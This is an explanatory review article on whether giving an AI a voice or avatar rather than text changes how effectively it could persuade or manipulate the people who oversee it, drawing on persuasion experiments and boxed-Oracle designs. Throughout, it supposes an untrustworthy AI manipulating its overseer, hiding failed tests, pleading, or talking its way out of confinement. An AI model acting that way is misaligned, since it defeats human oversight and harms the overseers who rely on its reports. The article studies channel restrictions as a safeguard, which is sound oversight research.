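# Text, voice and video: does the communication channel change how well an AI can manipulate people?

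## What a channel carries, and how manipulation is measured

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems type and read, many speak and listen, and some talk to an avatar, a visible character that speaks for the AI in real time. The choice of channel is usually a matter of convenience. It becomes a safety question when the AI may not be trustworthy but an overseer has to talk to it in order to check, approve or direct its work. An AI with goals that its developers did not intend could try to talk the overseer into approving something harmful. Whoever sets up the arrangement therefore has to decide whether to give the AI a voice or a face, or limit it to a few lines of text.

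Restricting the channel is an old idea. Proposals to "box" a powerful AI would cut it off from the world except for a single output through which it answers questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on controlling such a system, calls it an "Oracle AI" and concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable difficulties. One is that answers affect whoever reads them, so a skilled enough Oracle might trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more freedom.

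Some writers on this risk have imagined the strongest AI persuader as having a face. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* proposes a test for "highly competent persuasion" in which people first hear that the AI may be lying to them, then talk for as long as they like to a charismatic avatar that can show them fake sources. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that a person will trust it above other sources of information for the next few days afterwards. It is an open question how much, if anything, the avatar would add to the same words shown as text.

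### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what a person believes or does through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction. A rational persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine and reject, while a manipulator exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, so that the person never properly examines the case. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealment, since the most effective manipulation leaves people unaware of how or why their judgement is changing.

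The terms "persuasion" and "manipulation" have no settled usage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect, which makes manipulation its opposite rather than a form of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Some cases are clear, though. An AI that shows its overseer the full test results and argues from them is persuading. If it leaves out the failed tests, or pleads in a wounded voice that a delay would let everyone down, it is manipulating. Leaving out the tests would mislead the overseer in any channel, but the AI can only use a wounded voice in one that carries sound.

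Most experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense, usually by asking people to rate their agreement before and after a conversation. A lie can shift that rating as much as a sound argument can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive impact. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). Some risk assessments don't separate manipulation from other persuasion. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation".

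Ethics is the other obstacle, because experimenters may not harm people to find out whether an AI can. Akbulut and colleagues work around this with two measures. They count the manipulative cues in the AI's messages as a proxy for harm in the process, and they measure changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments may have produced part of the change. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Restricting the channel could therefore make an AI's messages less effective without reducing how often it attempts manipulation.

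Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, whereas an overseer knows and has professional reasons to be suspicious. It is hard to say which way this biases the evidence, since suspicion may protect an overseer but months of daily contact may wear it down. One experiment summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer to an overseer's situation. It paid 108 people for good performance on realistic tasks with 40,000-word documents and measured bad decisions, which an overseer has to avoid. AI sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points within half an hour, but the experiment had no human comparison group.

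### Two meanings of bandwidth

People often describe speech and video as "higher bandwidth" than text, but the term conflates two properties. Cue richness is the number of social signals a channel carries besides the words. Typed text has few, speech adds prosody (the pitch, rhythm, loudness and tone of the voice), and video adds the face and gestures. Information rate is the number of words or claims a channel delivers per minute.

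Cue richness and information rate can move in opposite directions, because people read faster than they talk. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, and audiobooks at 140 to 180. In ten minutes, an average reader takes in 2,380 words and a listener 1,500, so giving the AI a voice adds cues but cuts the information rate by 37%.

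A speed of 150 words a minute reflects how people like to talk, but listeners can follow much faster speech. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, which compares reading and listening speeds, cites several studies in which comprehension stayed high up to 275 words a minute. A synthetic voice at that speed would get through 2,750 words in ten minutes, more than the average reader. The comfortable speed is lower for dense material, and Brysbaert cites research that puts the ideal for information-heavy radio news at 170 words a minute. A voice assistant at a conversational pace will usually be slower than text, but its designer could change that with a setting.

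The second correction is that people write chat messages much more slowly than they speak. The champion debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues hired to argue by text chat wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over it, or 34 words a minute. At that pace, a person would write about 340 words in ten minutes, less than a quarter of what they could say aloud. The AI systems in the study averaged 294 words per reply and produced them in under a second, so the only limit was the reader, who would need about 74 seconds to read each reply. Typed chat is therefore slower than speech when two people converse, but faster when an AI writes to a person, so findings about people typing to each other do not carry over directly to people reading what an AI has typed.

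Word count is also only a rough measure of information, since a long reply may consist of pleasantries. Some researchers instead measure information density, which is the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation.

### Immediacy, records and the ways to narrow a channel

Immediacy, meaning whether replies come at once, also matters to an overseer. In a spoken conversation, each side expects an answer within a second or two, while someone reading a written report can take a day to think or ask a colleague before responding. Typed chat with an AI falls in between, because the AI replies instantly but the person can take as long as they like. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast AI messages may give people less chance to evaluate claims and think of counterarguments. They did not test this possible explanation separately.

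The other property is whether a record remains that other people can read. Text leaves one automatically, but speech has to be recorded, and a transcript of the recording omits the prosody. A colleague could read the 1,500-word transcript of a ten-minute call in a little over six minutes and find every false statement in it, but the transcript wouldn't show a tone that made the overseer feel guilty. A written record also helps the overseer who had the conversation because, as Brysbaert points out, listeners, unlike readers, have little control over the pace and cannot go back to a passage they misunderstood.

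Narrowing is any deliberate limit on a channel. Each of the four properties suggests its own form of it.

| Property | Typed chat with an AI | Spoken conversation with an AI | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue richness | Low: wording, punctuation, emoji | High: prosody, plus a face if there is an avatar | Remove the face, or both face and voice |
| Information rate | About 238 words a minute, set by the reader | About 150 words a minute, set by the voice | Cap the length or number of messages, or allow only answers from a fixed list |
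| Immediacy | Instant replies; the person can pause | Instant replies; the person feels pressed to answer | Delay the AI's replies or deliver them in batches |
| Record | Automatic and complete | Only with recording; a transcript loses the tone | Permit only channels that leave a text others can read |

A fixed list of answers is the most severe of these limits. A choice between yes and no carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three. An AI confined to such answers can still give a wrong one, but it cannot plead, flatter or hide a weak point among many strong-sounding ones. It also cannot explain to the overseer why the code is safe.

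As the table shows, an organisation that removes an AI's voice without limiting how much it writes reduces the cues but raises the information rate, from about 1,500 words in ten minutes to about 2,380. To reduce both, the organisation would also have to limit the length of the AI's text. There is experimental evidence that limits on speed and length weaken AI persuasion.

### How experiments measure influence

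To compare channels, researchers measure how far people moved, most often as a shift in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three such ratings before and after each conversation and compared the result with that of a control group, whose members had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The control group accounts for the small drift in people's answers when they answer the same question twice. Simon likens a shift of about ten points to going from mildly opposing beer to being lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

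Other experiments measure what people do. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants one task that asked for a commitment in principle and another that involved money. Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away any part of a £1 bonus, and a conversation with an AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence. Changes in opinions and in actions are both often reported in "percentage points", but the term means different things. A ten-point rise in opinion means the average rating rose by ten on the scale, while a ten-point rise in petition signing means ten more people in every hundred signed.

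An AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask UK adults to sign real petitions, and measured both support for the petition and actual signatures. The two effects had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second study. Eight strategies are very few for estimating a correlation, but their ranking shows the same pattern. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, with 16 extra signers per hundred people, against 24 for a strategy that combined every technique. An overseer's approval is also an action, so a channel that shifts opinions more might not win more approvals,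 and most studies have no measure that would reveal the difference.

The result also depends on when the effect is measured. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline makes the effect much less worrying for an election, but it is less reassuring when an overseer clicks "approve" a minute after the conversation ends.

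Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the outcome among individuals). If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 10 points is *d* = 0.4 and one of 2.5 points is *d* = 0.1.

### How many people a comparison needs

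A study can easily be too small to find a difference that exists. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offered a rule simple enough to memorise. With the difference expressed in standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

people. This gives an 80% chance (the study's "power") of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, if the true effect is *d*. The 16 is a rounded figure. It comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that secures the 80%.

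Detecting a large effect of *d* = 0.8 requires 16 / 0.64 = 25 people in each group. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.1 requires 16 / 0.01 = 1,600, so comparing text, voice and avatar would take 4,800 people. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Differences between channels may well be small, since the recent large studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small advantages for video over text in political messaging.

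Many comparisons of modality, the form in which a message arrives, are much smaller than that. In *Future You* (2025), people took part in an exercise with an AI-generated version of their future selves, by text, by voice or through an avatar. Hope rose by 0.33 points with text and by 0.37 with either voice or the avatar, and the paper reports no advantage for any modality. Its test statistics imply that the text and voice groups had about 23 people each. By Lehr's rule, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is 4 / √n, which for 23 people per group is *d* = 0.83. The observed gap of 0.04 points between text and voice is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and confirming a gap that small would take about 3,600 people per group. The result is compatible with no difference, and also with a moderate advantage for either channel.

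Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 25 people per group, an observed difference has to reach about *d* = 0.57 to be significant. If adding a voice has a true effect of 0.1, any study this size that reports a significant benefit overstates it more than fivefold. Studies that found no significant benefit are also less likely to be published.

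## Theories of why a richer channel might persuade more, or less

Small studies can miss a real difference between channels or exaggerate a trivial one, so it helps to know what to expect before looking at the results. Researchers have been predicting how channels affect persuasion since the 1970s, when the new ones were the conference call and the video link, and they still disagree on whether a voice or a face should help a persuader. Most of their theories concern how many social cues a channel carries. A separate argument, from the literature on boxed AI, concerns how much an AI can transmit and involves almost no psychology.

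### Why a voice or a face might help

The oldest of these theories concerns social presence, the sense of dealing with another person rather than a device. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced it in a 1976 book that, according to AURA Lab's *Social presence theory*, drew on British studies of audio and video conferencing. *Social Presence Theory* gives their definition as the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction", together with the closeness that results. A channel has high social presence if people using it stay aware that someone else is there.

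To predict that presence increases persuasion, one must also assume that people find it harder to doubt, interrupt or refuse someone who seems to be there. If they do, an avatar should influence people most, a voice less and text least. Presence may also affect how much people reveal. AURA Lab gives the example of a graduate seminar whose members tend to disclose more after it moves from text-only discussion boards to live video. An overseer who talks more freely would give an untrustworthy AI more information to use in manipulating them.

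Huo, Li and Lin (2026) tested part of this chain in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*. They showed 536 people in China a video in which a presenter labelled as AI gave advice about sleep. One version used a stylised 3D character who mostly stood still and recited the information. The other used a more photorealistic presenter who gestured, greeted the viewers and addressed them directly. The more human-like version clearly raised social presence (standardised coefficient 0.475) but had no significant direct effect on trust in the advice (−0.041, 95% confidence interval −0.196 to 0.114).

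Huo and colleagues did find an indirect path. People who felt more presence rated the presenter as more credible, and those who did trusted the advice more. But participants gave all three ratings at the same time, so the pattern could partly come from people who rate everything highly. The livelier video also ran 28 seconds longer. Both presenters were avatars that spoke, so the experiment doesn't show what a voice adds to text. It does suggest that designers can raise presence quite easily without gaining much trust.

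Media richness theory comes from research on how managers communicate. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, defined richness as "the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval". They ranked face-to-face conversation as the richest medium, followed by the telephone, letters and memos, impersonal documents, and tables of numbers. They based the ranking on how quickly feedback comes, how many cues the medium carries, how personal it is, and how varied its language can be. Daft and Lengel were writing about managers trying to understand one another, but false information can change someone's understanding as quickly as true information.

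Their theory distinguishes uncertainty from "equivocality". Uncertainty means lacking the answer to a question one knows how to ask. Daft and Lengel compare it to twenty questions, where each yes or no brings the player closer to the object. Equivocality means that people do not know what to ask, or read the same facts in conflicting ways. Their example is whether to buy another company, which managers can only settle by talking until they reach a shared view. Rich media suit equivocal matters, and lean media work well for messages that everyone already knows how to interpret.

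An overseer faces both uncertainty and equivocality. Whether a program passed its tests is a matter of uncertainty, which one written line can settle. Whether an odd shortcut in that program is acceptable is equivocal, so under the theory a spoken discussion should sway the overseer more than a memo would. A voice would then have the most influence on questions where the overseer has little to check it against.

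The ranking is dated, though, because the written media of 1986 were slow, while an AI chatbot replies at once, in everyday language, and fits its answer to the reader. Typed chat with an AI therefore has three of Daft and Lengel's four properties and lacks only the additional cues. By their criteria, the gap in richness between AI text and AI speech should be much smaller than the gap between a memo and a phone call. AURA Lab's *Media richness theory* notes that later theories also qualify the assumption that text is permanently impoverished.

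People may not need a voice or a face to treat a machine socially. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people mindlessly applied social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers. This line of research is called "Computers Are Social Actors". The usual explanation is evolutionary. For most of human history only living things behaved socially, so people respond automatically to social signals even when they know a machine is producing them. More signals should trigger more of these responses, which favours voice and avatars. However, the best-known experiment fits poorly with that prediction, because plain text was enough to produce a social response.

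In that experiment, published in 1994, a computer taught Stanford students some facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. It had no voice or face and never called itself "I". Ten students rated the computer's performance on that same computer and gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while ten others rated it on an identical machine in another room and gave it 4.5. The students seemed to be polite to the computer, as people are to an interviewer who asks to be rated.

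Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty, because in the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mail, and were surprised by a computer that behaved socially. Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants today may assume all computers share their data, and so could have been equally polite to both machines. By Lehr's rule, groups of this size can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.5 or more, so the study may have missed a smaller politeness effect.

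The result may not carry over to current AI. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that social habits should still apply to chatbots, because they are newer than desktop computers and give more advanced social cues. But if novelty is the cause, the effect should fade with use. Heyselaar cites studies of robot tutors whose advantage over traditional teaching shrank after three weeks. In that case, an overseer who speaks to the same AI every day would be most susceptible at the start.

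### Why it might depend on how carefully people think

Two other models make the audience's effort the central variable, whereas the theories so far treat the audience as much the same from one occasion to the next. According to Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), these two models inspired most of the persuasion research of their time. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's version, persuasion takes a "central route" when people examine the arguments and a "peripheral route" when they rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's reputation. Shelly Chaiken's version calls the two modes "systematic" and "heuristic". Systematic thinking requires both ability and motivation (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015), whereas heuristic thinking needs little knowledge or time and draws on cues that are easy to notice.

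Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable communicator. Some expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. They changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. Readers who expected to discuss something else responded to likability rather than the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) cite two earlier experiments with a similar pattern, in which the source's credibility mattered more to people who were less involved.

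This matters for comparing channels because a voice or a face adds cues about the speaker, such as warmth and confidence, and makes the arguments harder to examine, since a listener can't easily slow down or go back. A strong, complicated argument should therefore do better in text. A weak argument should do better aloud or on video if the speaker is appealing, while an unappealing speaker should do worse in those channels. Chaiken and Alice Eagly tested this reasoning by presenting the same message as text, audio and video.

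*An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* compared powerful and powerless styles of speaking across print, audio and audiovisual messages. The channel changed how much the style affected people's attitudes to the recommendation, but not how much it affected their opinion of the speaker. People apparently noticed the style in every channel but gave it different weight when judging the recommendation.

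Text has surface cues too. Chaiken lists surface and structural characteristics among the cues people use when they make little effort. A long, neatly numbered reply can look well reasoned before anyone has read it. Removing an AI's voice takes away one source of easy impressions but leaves these text cues in place.

An overseer has more reason to think systematically than someone chatting about politics for a small payment, because the decision is part of the overseer's job and may need defending later. The channel might therefore matter very little when the workload is light. By the fortieth approval request of the day, the overseer is short of both time and motivation, and a confident voice could have more influence.

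Careful thinking is also an incomplete defence. In Chaiken's experiment, the people moved by extra arguments were the attentive ones, and an AI can produce as many arguments as its reader will tolerate. Reading slowly exposes bad reasoning, but not a false test result that the overseer can't check. If the two-route models are right, restricting an AI to text protects against charm much more than against fabricated evidence.

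### Why a voice or a face might get in the way

In the 1990s the communication researcher Joseph Walther challenged the usual view of missing cues. He observed that people who type to each other sometimes grow closer than people who meet in person, and called such communication "hyperpersonal". A reader with few cues about the writer guesses at the rest, and tends to guess favourably if the exchange has begun well. The writer can choose what to show and edit out anything unflattering. Each then responds warmly to an improved version of the other, which encourages both to continue.

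On this account, a voice or a face can weaken the effect by replacing an imagined partner with a specific one. Text should therefore produce at least as much liking and trust as voice, especially over many conversations, because idealising someone takes time. Walther was writing about people, and it is uncertain how far the idea extends to a partner the reader knows is artificial. An overseer reading dry technical prose probably won't imagine a charming friend, but may well imagine a careful and impartial expert, and a badly timed laugh from a synthetic voice might end that illusion.

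A voice might also make people more aware that someone is trying to persuade them. This awareness, called persuasion knowledge, can prompt resistance. An artificial voice may arouse it by sounding like an advertisement or a sales call. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), an experiment with virtual assistants, voice could also raise persuasion knowledge because it took more mental effort than text. That mechanism is a little surprising, since under the two-route models a harder task should leave less attention for noticing a sales pitch.

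Any protection of this kind depends on the voice sounding artificial, so better speech synthesis would weaken it. It also matters less for an overseer whose instructions already include a warning that the AI may try to manipulate them, because they are on guard in every channel.

### Counting the messages an AI can choose from

These theories all take the message as given and predict how its delivery changes its effect. The argument from the literature on boxed AI starts instead with how many different messages the AI could send. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in *Thinking inside the box* that an Oracle's answers can win over its controllers. Limiting the number of possible messages is one response to that weakness.

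*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes the worst case: the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest reward for escaping, and at least one message it could send would eventually lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an Oracle with unrestricted output will find that message and send it. The paper's "low-bandwidth Oracle" can only choose from a list of answers that its designers know or strongly suspect to be safe, which at the extreme is just yes and no. For more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

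The size of the list follows from the number of bits. An answer of *b* bits selects one of

2^*b*

possible messages, and a list of *N* answers carries log₂ *N* bits. A menu of ten items therefore carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, against one bit for yes or no. A 300-word reply has roughly 1,800 characters, including spaces. English is so predictable that one bit per character is a reasonable rough figure, so the reply carries about 1,800 bits, and the number of possible replies has 542 digits.

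In practice, a short list of possible answers can be checked in advance and a long one can't. At a minute per answer, a person could check the ten-item menu in ten minutes. A list of 1,024 answers (10 bits) would take 17 hours, and a list of about a million (20 bits) would take about two years without sleep. Nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of the possible 300-word replies.

Speech gives the AI a larger range of messages to choose from if it controls its own delivery, because it can say each sentence with different pauses and emphasis. A standard digital telephone line transmits 64,000 bits a second, or 3.8 million a minute, while the 150 words spoken in that minute amount to about 900 bits by the same rough count as before. Listeners can't hear most of the differences those extra bits can encode, so the useful range is far smaller than 3.8 million bits suggests, but it is still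 larger than a transcript's. If the designers instead record one fixed reading of each menu item, the AI has no more choice than it would in text.

This argument is sound, but it only establishes a limit on which messages the AI can choose, not on how strongly each one works. For example, if an overseer asks the AI whether a system is ready for release and trusts the reply, a single "yes" is enough to get the system released.

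A simple model separates the number of bits carried by the AI's choice of answer from how far that choice can move the overseer's opinion. In the model, the possible answers' effects on that opinion follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ points, and the AI always picks the most effective answer. With two independent answers to choose from, it gains on average 0.56σ over an answer picked at random. With ten, it gains 1.54σ, which is about 3 points if σ is 2 and about 15 points if σ is 10. The choice among ten answers carries 3.3 bits in both cases. The number of bits determines the multiplier, while σ depends on the overseer's trust, the stakes and perhaps the voice that delivers the answer.

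Short answers can also change the events they describe. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an Oracle forecasting the profits of 26 fictional companies, with investors and customers reacting to the forecasts. Under their rules, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the Oracle publicly predicted 6. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that free wording makes this worse because the Oracle may choose the phrasing that makes its answer come true. Limiting the Oracle to a fixed list of answers removes that choice, but a forecast from the list can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

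The information in repeated answers also adds up, so *n* answers of *b* bits each carry *nb* bits. An overseer who asks 20 yes-or-no questions a day receives 1,800 bits over 90 working days, as much as in one 300-word reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that answers that are safe individually may not be safe in combination. In their example, the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. Two 5-bit answers could convey this, since 32 × 32 = 1,024, but nobody has established that every pair is safe. Their conditions for asking more than one question are that the Oracle's reward depends only on its current answer and that the overseer can verify that answer before asking the next question.

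The second condition rules out a lot of useful work, and so does requiring a list of permitted answers, because someone has to know the question before writing the list. In Daft and Lengel's equivocal problems, people don't know the question. An overseer can use a list to learn which of ten known faults a program has, but not to learn that the real problem is an eleventh. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that a list can sometimes work for subtler questions. To learn which research project is the most promising, a funder could let the Oracle pick one from a list, fund that project and a randomly chosen one, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, though this means paying for a second project.

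They also describe a design that leaves the length of the answer alone and changes the incentive. Their "counterfactual Oracle" earns a reward only on rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system compares the answer with what later happens. In symbols, the reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the answer *o* stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and *S* scores how well the answer predicted the outcome *F*. Persuading a reader earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader. The design only works for questions that the automatic system can score, and only if the Oracle has no goal besides this reward. Where those conditions hold, it needs no limit on bandwidth.

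The bit count and the psychological theories lead to different predictions about which channel gives an AI the most influence and when the channel matters.

| Account | Channel with the most influence | When the channel should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Social presence | Avatar, then voice, then text | When doubting or refusing would feel rude |
| Media richness | Avatar, then voice, with typed chat not far behind | When the facts allow several readings |
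| Social habits towards computers | Voice and avatar, though text may be enough | While the technology is new |
| Two-route models | Text for strong, complex arguments; voice or avatar for an appealing speaker with weak ones | When people are tired, rushed or uninvolved |
| Hyperpersonal communication | Text | Over many conversations |
| Persuasion knowledge | Text, if the voice sounds artificial | When people are not already on guard |
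| Bit count | No prediction about strength; the range of messages grows with length and with control over delivery | When answers are long or numerous |

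## Experiments giving the same message as text, audio and video

To measure what a voice or face adds, researchers can keep the words fixed and change only the channel. Psychologists were already doing this in the 1930s with live speeches, loudspeakers and mimeographed copies, and reviewers came to agree that speech persuades better than print. Chaiken (1975) reexamined these studies in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* and found weaker evidence than that consensus implied. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and in one study the lecture and the pamphlet were worded differently. A 1952 experiment was more suggestive. Students understood material about minority groups better when they read it, but their attitudes changed more when they heard it, although the difference in attitude change was of borderline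 significance.

### Hard and easy messages

Chaiken proposed that text helps people understand an argument, while a voice or a face makes them more willing to accept it. The most persuasive channel should then depend on how hard the argument is to follow. Chaiken tested this in a master's thesis supervised by Alice Eagly, and their 1976 article made the result well known.

In the thesis experiment, 252 students read about a company that had stopped paying its workers a Christmas bonus. They then received a law student's case for the company as a transcript, a tape recording or a video. The easy version had about 20 words per sentence. The hard version made the same points in sentences of about 30 words and used rarer vocabulary, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". Another 47 students gave their opinion without receiving the case. Compared with them, the six groups of 42 moved towards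 the company's side by these amounts on a 15-point scale:

| Message | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

The easy message worked best on video and the hard one in writing. The test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the gap between video and text was a little over half a standard deviation for each message. The overall reversal was highly significant, but the individual comparisons are less certain. By Lehr's rule, groups of 42 can reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.62 or more. Within each message, the only difference significant at the strict 1% level Chaiken used was between text and audio for the hard one.

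Comprehension explains part of the pattern. Readers recalled an average of 2.4 of the law student's three arguments, listeners 2.0 and viewers 1.9. People also disliked listening to or watching the hard version. Once Chaiken adjusted for how much people remembered and how pleasant they found the experience, difficulty no longer had a significant effect on persuasion by audio or video.

Readers also had the advantage of extra time. Everyone got seven minutes for a message of about 955 words, which an average reader finishes in four. Readers could use the other three minutes to reread the difficult parts, while listeners and viewers heard everything once.

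Readers understood the hard and easy wording about equally well, so it is harder to explain why the hard wording persuaded them more. They rated the law student as slightly more expert when the language was difficult, but the difference was not significant. Dense prose may simply impress people. This matters for an overseer, who is more likely to be reading a technical report than a simple appeal. If the AI's case for approval is complicated, limiting the AI to text could make that case more persuasive.

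Chaiken also tested prosody and body language by having an amateur actor deliver the spoken versions either confidently or hesitantly. The students clearly noticed the difference in delivery, but their opinions did not differ significantly between the two styles. With 84 people hearing or seeing each style, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about *d* = 0.44.

### Likeable and dislikeable speakers

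In a second paper, *Communication modality as a determinant of persuasion* (1983), Chaiken and Eagly varied how likeable the communicator was. The likeable communicator was more persuasive in audio and video than in print, while the dislikeable one was more persuasive in print. Adding a voice or a face therefore magnified the audience's reaction to the speaker, whether good or bad.

This result and the earlier one fit the two-route prediction that a voice or a face draws attention to the speaker and makes the argument harder to examine. People can still follow an easy argument while attending to the speaker, but they miss part of a hard one. In the 1975 experiment, readers felt less distracted from the content (10.3 on a 15-point scale where higher meant less distracted) than listeners (8.6) or viewers (8.4), which supports this account.

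*Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016), a textbook chapter, draws on this research to recommend that sources the audience likes appear live or on video, and that less popular ones use writing or audio. The advice about audio doesn't match the 1983 result, in which a voice alone made the dislikeable speaker less persuasive. Developers presumably choose voices that people will like, so a voice would usually help an AI, as it helped the likeable speaker.

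People who read a message are still influenced by its source. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, female college students read a description of someone as likeable or not, or as expert or not, and then heard or read that person's advertisement for a mobile phone. Those who heard the advertisement were influenced more by likeability, and less by expertise, than those who read it. An AI restricted to text might therefore lose the benefit of a pleasant voice but still benefit, perhaps more, from a reputation for being right.

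### Political video against its transcript

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of fixed messages, reported in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. It consisted of two experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 political video advertisements on subjects such as healthcare and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or see nothing.

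Wittenberg and colleagues distinguished between believing that the event in the clip had happened and being persuaded by its message, which people often confuse. For example, belief meant thinking that Senator Bernie Sanders really had said that public college tuition should be free, and persuasion meant agreeing that it should be.

| Difference, in standard deviations | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
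|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text over no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video raised belief about three times as much as it raised agreement. Its advantage in agreement was only 0.08, so an experiment with separate groups would need about 2,500 people in each to detect it reliably. Wittenberg and colleagues could measure it precisely because each person rated several messages. This advantage varied little with people's age, party or political knowledge, and every clip raised belief more than any clip raised agreement.

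Whether a difference of 0.08 standard deviations counts as "minimal" depends on the comparison. It amounts to two points on a 0 to 100 scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. But reading the transcript of an advertisement moved people by only 0.07 standard deviations, so showing the video instead roughly doubled the effect. A single advertisement does very little in either form. We can't tell from the study whether showing a face would also double the effect of a long conversation that already moves people by ten points, or would again add about two points.

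Video's larger effect in the study was to increase belief that a statement was made. That effect is mostly irrelevant when an overseer talks to an avatar, because the overseer has no reason to doubt that the AI said what it appears to say. It would matter if the AI offered video as evidence, such as a screen recording of a successful test. However, the clips in the study were all genuine, and Wittenberg and colleagues leave to later research whether fabricated footage has the same effect.

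The design could have made video's advantage look either too large or too small. A transcript with descriptions of the visuals is duller than an article written to be read, so text probably did worse than it could have. But participants had to pay attention to whatever they were given, whereas someone scrolling through social media may stop for a video and ignore a paragraph. Overseers are also supposed to read what they receive, so their situation is closer to the experiment than to social media.

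Video's advantage here was about a fifth as large as in Chaiken's easy condition (0.57). Chaiken's study used one message and small groups, so its estimate is much less certain. The newer study provides little evidence about difficult arguments, because advertisers and popular YouTube channels try to be easy to follow. The evidence for Chaiken's finding that text suits difficult material is therefore still much weaker than the evidence that video makes simple political appeals slightly more persuasive.

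### Hearing someone who disagrees

An overseer who is about to reject an AI's proposal has to judge how seriously to take the AI's opposing view. *The Humanizing Voice* (Schroeder, Kardas and Epley, 2017) studied how the channel affects this judgement when both sides are people. In the first of four experiments, six people explained their views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Another 296 people watched, heard or read one of these explanations and rated the speaker on traits such as rationality and refinement, from −3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more).

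Among the 178 participants who did not share the speaker's view, the average rating was 0.06 with the transcript, 0.63 with the audio and 0.82 with the video. The difference between audio and transcript was *d* = 0.55, while the further gain from seeing the speaker was not significant, so most of the increase seems to come from hearing the voice.

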